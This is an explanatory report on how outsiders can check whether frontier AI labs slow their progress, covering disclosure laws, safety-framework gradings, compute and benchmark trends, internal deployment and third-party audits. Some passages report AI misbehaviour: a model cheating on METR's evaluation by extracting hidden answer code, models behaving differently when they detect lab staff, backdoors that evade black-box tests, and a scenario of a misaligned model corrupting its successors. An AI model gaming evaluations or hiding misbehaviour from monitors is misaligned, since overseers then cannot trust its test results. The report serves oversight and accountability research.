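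European fines could seriously deter labs from giving incorrect or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information, but the AI Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass a threshold of 10^25 operations, which can happen during training. But the Act applies to models on the European market, so it largely excludes a model that a lab uses only for its own research and that is not essential to a product or service for others.

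None of these laws requires a lab to publish its training schedule or how far it has departed from that schedule. A lab could comply with all of them and leave the public unable to tell whether it had delayed a training run by six weeks.

### Grading the documents

Several groups score what labs publish. The study most relevant to restraint is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, released in December 2025 by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the top scorer could have gained 17 percentage points by adopting what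 its competitors already did.

Nearly all the companies failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and nearly all failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate. A framework without a stopping point gives outsiders little to test, even if the lab is conscientious. But the scores are based on written policies, so a lab could raise its score with better drafting, and a cautious lab that wrote little down would score badly.

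The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford, is broader. Its December 2025 edition used 100 indicators to score how much 13 companies disclosed about their data, computing power, models and the models' effects. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though not all of the drop reflects growing secrecy, because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about training data and computing power. The index should not be treated as a measure of restraint, because a company like IBM, which is not competing to train the most capable models, has fewer secrets to protect and less to hold back from.

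The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices from A to F. Its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index* used public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the five other companies grades in the D range. No company scored above D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could outmatch people. The panel judges more than the wording of policies, but most of its evidence comes from the companies.

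All three gradings predate the pacing debate. Even a new edition would mainly show what a lab had promised and how precisely, and could not show whether the numbers in the lab's risk report were right.

### Anthropic's "factor of 2"

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its work on new models considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This statement shows how much can depend on a detail the public does not see.

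The number mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution could plausibly explain the change. The threshold is an early warning that AI is starting to drive its own development.

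A reader with only the public text would have concluded that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, but could not have told how close it was, because the sentence fits a speedup of 1.3 as well as one of 1.9. ai.rud.is pointed out at the time that elsewhere in the report Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, partly because models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests. That is a reason to doubt the measurements, but it does not show that the speedup was close to the threshold.

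*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

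A reader of the public sentence might reasonably have put the chance that the speedup exceeded two at, say, 5% or 10%. Anthropic privately thought its estimate was probably too high, which implies a chance below 50% but is compatible with an illustrative 30% or 40%. The public sentence was not false, because it agreed with the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, which was most of what a reader needed when the estimate was so close to the threshold. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect a sentence like this, so the legal ban on misleading statements may do little to prevent this kind of omission.

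In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluator agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that the company had already crossed the early warning threshold by then. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended on what was missing. (Anthropic made much heavier use of the same right in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate measurement of the company's rate of progress.)

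The correction came nearly four months after the date the report covers. In the meantime, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen METR's unredacted findings, thought Anthropic had already met it. "Not yet by a factor of 2", "at least 1.5" and "may imminently meet" could all describe a lab whose speedup was 1.97 throughout, so the apparent increase may come only from the wording.

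In its previous report, in February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's review in May concluded that the report did not adequately support this. The argument drew on a survey of staff about their use of the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing response as a negative one. The argument also left out the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, which the factor of 2 later addressed.

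METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because newer evidence supported the conclusion, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR also wrote an updated review anticipating Anthropic's changes to the public report, but recommended that people read its original review, which addressed the text Anthropic first submitted.

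In both reviews, METR accepted the overall risk level but disputed part of the case for it. That is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's main judgements, but less so for somebody checking restraint, because promises in a framework usually depend on thresholds, and the public text was least informative about the threshold. A careful reader could have noticed the weak survey in February, but could not have found the words "it seems plausible" in August because the public text did not include them.

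### OpenAI's November figures

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, its first set of measurements that outsiders can follow over time. They cover research inputs (staff use of AI agents and its cost), how researchers work, and outputs such as experiments, changed lines of code and scores on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents.

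These figures would make some future claims easier to question. If OpenAI said it had restricted its agents' role in capability research, spending on agents and the number of experiments should fall, or at least stop growing. A lab could explain away a rise in one of these figures, but a continued rise in all of them would be harder to explain. This comparison would require OpenAI to keep publishing the figures with the same definitions, which nothing obliges it to do.

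The second disclosure concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. To compute log-perplexity, researchers give the model text it has not trained on, take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, average these logarithms and reverse the sign:

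log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual token)

N is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would score 0. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means a perplexity of e^0.99, or about 2.7, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.76 means a perplexity of about 2.1. This score is also the loss that pretraining is meant to reduce, so it directly tracks progress in that phase.

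*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a measure that labs could compare and use in shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. According to overfeed.news (*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between roughly 0.68 and 0.70.

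Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. An outsider can therefore check a promise to slow pretraining against the trend before the promise, a baseline that most such promises lack.

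The figures also don't seem like an attempt to look restrained, since they show OpenAI speeding up in a year when it was announcing pauses. They may still have helped the company by advertising its progress to customers and investors.

The measure would not detect OpenAI's pause in August, because the pause did not cover pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models improved greatly through later stages of training and longer reasoning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured this kind of improvement in models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.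 If that holds for the leading labs, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a complete freeze on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

Short delays would be hard to see even in pretraining. At OpenAI's 2026 rate, six weeks of progress changes log-perplexity by about 0.018. OpenAI admits that the sample of text it tests on is small, and Mowshowitz reports worries that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the early part of the curve. Scores from different labs are not directly comparable, because their tokens and training data differ. Mowshowitz argues that each lab should publish its own series anyway, since the change from one model to the next matters most at first, and he called on Anthropic and Google to do so.

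Outsiders cannot recompute OpenAI's scores, because neither the test text nor the base models are public. OpenAI also chooses which models appear on the chart. If it left out a much better model, the curve would flatten just as if the lab had slowed down.

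## Signs visible from outside: computing power, releases and benchmark trends

Outsiders can find some evidence about a lab's pace without relying on the lab's own documents. Frontier models require huge data centers, and the companies that build, supply and finance them leave traces. Anyone can also note when a public model came out, what it costs and how well it scores on tests. Each of these signs could reveal some form of restraint, but none is closely linked to it.

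| Sign | Restraint it could reveal | Restraint it would miss | How a lab could race without changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | A cap on total computing power | Using chips for safety work instead of capabilities | Renting chips that another company bought |
| Data centre construction and power use | A decision not to expand | A delayed training run on existing chips | Moving chips from customers to research |
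| Company filings | Lower spending on research | A change of research aims within the same budget | Getting more out of each dollar |
| Hiring | Fewer new capability researchers | Moving existing staff to safety work | Having AI agents do more of the research |
| Release dates | A withheld or delayed product | Limits on in-house use | Using the finished model in-house |
| Prices | An end to ever larger, costlier models | A pause between models | Selling a small model and keeping the large one |
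| Scores of public models | Slower growth in capabilities | Limits on in-house use | Withholding the strongest model |

Outsiders can see when a lab releases a model, but they often can't tell the reason for the timing. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Claude Fable model, which someone watching only the dates might have attributed to caution. Long delays are easier to notice when the race is close. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that GPT-4 was the most capable public model for about a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months. A leading lab that held back its next model for six months would probably lose first place, but outsiders would see the same result if the lab had fallen behind.

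Hiring and prices are weaker signs. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, but postings do not show internal transfers, such as Anthropic's move of about 150 engineers to security and related work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessor. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* treats this as some evidence that the model was about five times larger, but scarce chips or strong demand can also raise prices.

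### Data centres seen from above

Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centres. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then search local permits for details such as the number of backup generators. They also count the cooling units outside each building, because the heat a data centre has to remove reflects the electricity its chips draw:

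IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

IT power is the most electricity the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server, gives the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they at first misidentified the type of cooling equipment and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

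An estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site that draws 100 megawatts would usually be estimated at between 71 and 140 megawatts. The database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It misses many smaller sites, and some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans to count.

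Satellite images are good at showing whether construction has stopped. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of the Wisconsin site in January 2025. But the images do not show why construction stopped. Large sites also take years to plan and build, so much of the current construction was decided on before the pacing debate. A lab could slow its research while the companies it rents data centers from kept building. Even when Epoch has measured a site well, who uses it is often secret.

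### Computing power by company

Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use, so the number of chips each company has bought is a poor guide to how much computing power it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each lab used at the end of 2025, whoever owned it. The estimates are in units equivalent to one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

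| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These estimates depend partly on information from the labs themselves. The OpenAI figure starts from the company's own statements that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives a separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, of 1.64 million H100 equivalents, which is close to the main estimate. The evidence for Anthropic conflicts. A leaked OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters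 of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, as could an error or bias in the memo.

Epoch's estimates of computing power are too imprecise to reliably reveal moderate restraint. The interval for OpenAI runs from 28% below the median to 25% above it, so if the company had quietly left a fifth of its capacity unused, the estimate might not have shown it. A freeze on expansion would be easier to detect, because Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

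### What the chips are doing

A lab can switch the same chips between research and serving customers, as Gan's model of a pause assumes, so its total computing power is a poor guide to its pace of research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025. A larger share went to R&D the year before.

Only a small part of the computing budget for research and development goes to the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on such computing in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3%. These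 percentages measure spending, not calculations performed, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

If half of a lab's computing power goes to research and a tenth of that half goes to final training runs, those runs take about 5% of the total. The lab could cancel all of them and use the chips for experiments or customers, and satellite images would still show the same cooling fans running. It could also start an unannounced run of normal size without a new building. Chips that securely report their own use might one day let outsiders detect such changes, but outsiders have no such reports now.

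A lab could also rent more computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. Outsiders would have difficulty noticing if a lab rented some of the rest.

Even under a verified freeze on computing power, a lab's AI capabilities would keep improving. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that if the computing power behind each training run stayed constant, better algorithms alone would raise capabilities at a little over half the usual pace. The uncertainty is large, from under 20% to about 90% of the usual pace.

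### How a capability index works

Test scores measure what a lab has achieved with its chips. Individual benchmarks are poor for following progress over several years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

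expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. For example, the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and an α of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 140 should score about 25% and one at 150 about 72%. A program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. This lets us compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

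Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch, the best public score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

The 14-point trend describes the best model from any lab, so one lab could slow down without changing it, and an outsider judging that lab has to follow its own models. Epoch's scores for six of OpenAI's main models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, rise by about 13.5 points a year on a straight-line fit, with a standard error of about 2.0 points, or 15%. But the same kind of fit to the four more expensive "Pro" versions that OpenAI released between October 2025 and April 2026 rises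 by about 20 points a year. A lab that promises a slower pace could appear to keep or break its promise depending on which products count, so the promise should name them.

Scores can also change because Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds results. Gemini 3 Pro has 154.0 points in one Epoch table and 153.1 in a later one. Epoch also warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. A lab that wanted to appear slow could presumably neglect the tests in the index.

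A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit. The essay *General capability* argues that the roughly straight line of Epoch's index and the exponential rise of METR's time horizon show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, if the index rose 14 points a year, the time horizon would grow sevenfold each year. If the index's slope fell by 25%, the time horizon would instead grow by a factor of about 4.3 each year, and people would disagree about whether to call that a sharp slowdown or still a race.

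### Whether progress has already accelerated

The baseline for a promised slowdown is uncertain, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) shows. The study used four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

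Each curve was fitted to the earlier results and tested on later ones, so that it would not be rewarded merely for fitting old data. The test was then repeated with one more result added. The curves were judged mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and labs have concentrated their training, so the speedup may not extend to other work.

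Several accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the pair of lines, and the study left the precise growth rate uncertain. This matters when judging a promise to slow down, because continuing along a straight line is restraint only if the lab's progress would otherwise have accelerated.

### How long a slowdown takes to show

Suppose a lab promises to cut its rate of progress by 25% and does so. After 12 months, an outsider estimates the new rate by fitting a line to the benchmark scores of the models released since the promise, with a standard error equal to 20% of the old rate. The measured drop should then be about 1.25 standard errors, which chance alone could easily produce. For a 25% drop to reach the common standard of two standard errors, the standard error would have to fall to 12.5% of the old rate.

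Waiting helps in two ways. A longer period makes the slope easier to see, and it also brings more releases to measure. If releases come at regular intervals, the standard error shrinks in proportion to the time raised to the power 1.5, which gives:

months needed = 12 × (20 / 12.5)^(2/3) ≈ 16

A promise to halve the rate would be easier to check, since the drop would reach two standard errors after about 10 months. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the measured drop is exactly 25%, that result is about 2.2 times as probable under a 25% cut as under no cut after 12 months, and 7.4 times after 16. An outsider who initially gave the 25% cut a 50% chance of being real would raise that to 69% at 12 months or 88% at 16. Random error could make the measured drop smaller than the real one, so about half of the labs that kept a promise to cut by 25% would still fall short of two standard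 errors at 16 months.

All these numbers are illustrative, and they treat the old rate as known, though in practice it has its own error. If that error were 15%, as in the line through OpenAI's six models, a 25% drop would be only 1.7 standard errors even with a perfect measurement of the new rate, so waiting for more data would not help. Detection is also delayed because the first models a lab releases after making a promise are often ones it trained before. If the first model trained under the promise came out six months after it was made, the 16 months would become 22.

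Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated data, but for an acceleration. Their method flagged an acceleration when the slope after a bend in the trend was sufficiently steeper than the slope before it. Under moderate noise, it caught a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. In real data, it found a bend in April 2024, when the pace rose by a factor of 1.95. A 25% cut is a much smaller change than a doubling, so a method sensitive enough to find it quickly would probably raise even more false alarms.

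This method can't detect short pauses. At 14 points a year, Anthropic's six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points of progress and its 14-day wait to about half a point, while the 90% interval for a recent frontier model's score typically extends two or three points in each direction.

### Models that outsiders never test

The main limitation of a capability index is that it includes only models that outsiders can test or whose developers publish scores. A lab can use a stronger model in its own research for months and still appear, from its public record, to be exercising restraint.

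In the spring of 2026, anyone following only Anthropic's general releases would have concluded that the company had slowed down, while its staff were already using a stronger model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version widely on 24 February. The company disclosed the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and offered it only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Between early February and late May, Anthropic's best generally available model rose from 155.0 to 157.7 on Epoch's index, a pace of about 9 points a year, compared with 14 for the industry. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview, which is probably slightly too high. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in two. Anthropic's generally available models caught up on 9 June,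 when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, 15 weeks after staff had started using Mythos Preview.

Anthropic chose to disclose Mythos Preview and later "Model 2", so these cases show only the gaps that a lab was willing to reveal. Gaps between training and release are not new. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. That implies a gap of roughly two to five months if he meant the original version, or six to nine if he meant the update.

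Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. A lab that keeps its best model to itself can use it to automate the work of researchers, its scarcest resource, and stay ahead through faster progress that regulators and competitors can't see. In Apollo's worst scenarios, neither of which would require a public release, a misaligned model corrupts the development of its successors, or a company gains enormous power before anyone outside notices.

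AI researchers disagree about whether labs will release models capable of AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that of 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected labs to release them. One described how a lab could train a large model, never sell it, and use it to teach the cheaper models that customers get. Others expected commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting to bring capabilities into the open. Hidden progress may also show up in later releases, since *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that labs use their internal models to help build public products. But outsiders who saw a sudden jump in public benchmark scores would learn of a race only after it had happened.

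Measurements from inside a lab, like METR's at Anthropic, avoid the problem, but a lab could also narrow the gap by publishing a little more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs report how their internal models score on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research, at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Labs would also report what share of the computing power they use to run models in-house goes to unreleased or specialised internal systems. Because such figures could push competitors to speed up, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive ones only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality. The lab would still produce the scores itself, but if it later released the model, anyone could rerun the tests to check whether it had reported the scores honestly.

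## Audits: access, independence and what a clean result means

A lab that publishes its own internal scores can leave some out, and the usual remedy is to let an independent auditor look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as work by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the lab's claims about safety and security, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power behind a training run. The auditor also evaluates the lab's systems and practices against relevant standards, which means measuring something, such as how well a model can hack.

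Claims of restraint need verification, but when the proposal appeared in January 2026, outside assessors mostly did evaluations instead, partly because labs' claims were too vague to verify. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work.

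What a clean result means depends on choices the lab and the auditor make before the audit starts, beginning with which claim to test. A lab could pass an audit of its flagship product while keeping a riskier model for its own use. Brundage and colleagues call this problem portfolio blindness, because the finding is true of the product but misleading about the company. Similarly, an audit of whether a lab ran its safety tests doesn't show whether it delayed a training run.

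### What the auditor may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends the model questions and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, and can train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the lab's documents, code, training data and internal test results.

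Casper and colleagues argue that questions and answers are not enough, because a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all. Testing can therefore reveal a problem but can't rule one out. A model with a backdoor, which misbehaves only when the input contains a certain phrase, will pass every test that lacks the phrase. A lab that knows the questions can also adjust the model's answers without fixing the flaw. Training often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and retraining on a few harmful examples can bring it back, so an auditor who isn't allowed to retrain the model can miss it.

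One of their examples is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with only black-box access can only collect answers and judge whether they look like flattery. But if an auditor with white-box access found that the model's internal activity contained no information about whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that the model could not flatter users in this way.

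*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access more favourably, calling it the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system itself and shows how it would behave in practice. The second advantage has since become less certain. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the nonprofit lab Transluce found in August 2026 that models tend to answer more cautiously when they believe they are talking to an AI lab's employee, though the effect was small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their raw reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers, that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor who reads the raw reasoning can therefore still miss the change in behaviour, and one who sees only the answers is even less likely to notice it.

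Access to a lab's records matters more than access to its model for checking a claim of restraint. A finished model's weights do not show whether training stopped for six weeks. Dated checkpoints show how far a run had got by a given day, if the auditor can trust the dates. But a lab can still hide what it had originally planned by withholding its plans or, almost as effectively, by handing over everything without explanation. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people. Engineers can explain why a run stopped, but if the lab chooses whom the auditor interviews, it can keep away those who disagree with the official explanation.

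Casper and colleagues suggest protecting a lab's secrets by letting auditors run their tests on the lab's servers without being able to copy the weights, or by having them work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do.

### When the audit takes place

Labs often invite outside testers shortly before releasing a model. By then training is over, and staff may have used the model for weeks, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. An auditor who arrives then has missed the period when the lab could have broken a promise about training or internal use.

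Testers have also had little time. METR said in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short period, and Brundage and colleagues found at the end of that year that testing windows rarely exceeded a few weeks and often shrank to days. A hurried tester will miss abilities that take time to bring out. The lab can also add a tool or loosen a filter after the test, so that the product in use is no longer the one that was tested.

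METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a test before release can be inconclusive even with fairly good access. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were left out.

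METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but for this it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. It also warned that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from a lab's monitoring. No traditional evaluation before release could rule this out, because the auditor would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

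### Who pays the auditor

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), payment never depends on the results, but an assessor may still hope for the next contract. Even an investigation of an incident can depend on the lab's money. According to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's inquiry into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident used $400,000 worth of tokens and ran on credits that OpenAI paid for.

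The best evidence on whether payment distorts audits comes from factories. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

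1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was too little to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the probability, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

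Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, whereas the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Plants under the new system also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular firms.

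Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much central payment would achieve alone. They expect the changes to depend on one another. For example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat measurements, and an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency if assignment were not random.

Auditing was also easier in Gujarat than it would be at a frontier lab. Pollution has agreed units and legal limits, a second team could measure the same chimney within a couple of weeks, and the regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas AI has only a handful of labs and few qualified auditors, so random assignment would change less. Independent payment would not be enough without a right of access, because auditors would still need a lab's permission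 to enter.

Financial auditing shows that rules and a right of access are not enough either. Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services, and approved accounts that concealed much of its debt. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of public companies under an oversight board and restricted what other services they may sell to companies they audit. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the American securities regulator had testified in favour of this.

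Andersen was supposed to apply established accounting rules, so investigators could show where it had gone wrong, but AI auditors have no comparable standard. This makes a lenient audit harder to distinguish from a reasonable one. Small evaluators may also depend on one client far more heavily than Andersen did. In other fields, auditors' independence often comes into question when one client provides 10% or 15% of their fees. Brundage and colleagues think that limit may be too low for an industry with so few clients. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry could pay for audits instead, but they don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on which works best.

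### Who may publish and what follows a bad finding

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required testers to get its written approval before publishing and classed the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. If OpenAI withheld a model, a tester bound by these terms would therefore have needed its permission to tell the public what the model could do.

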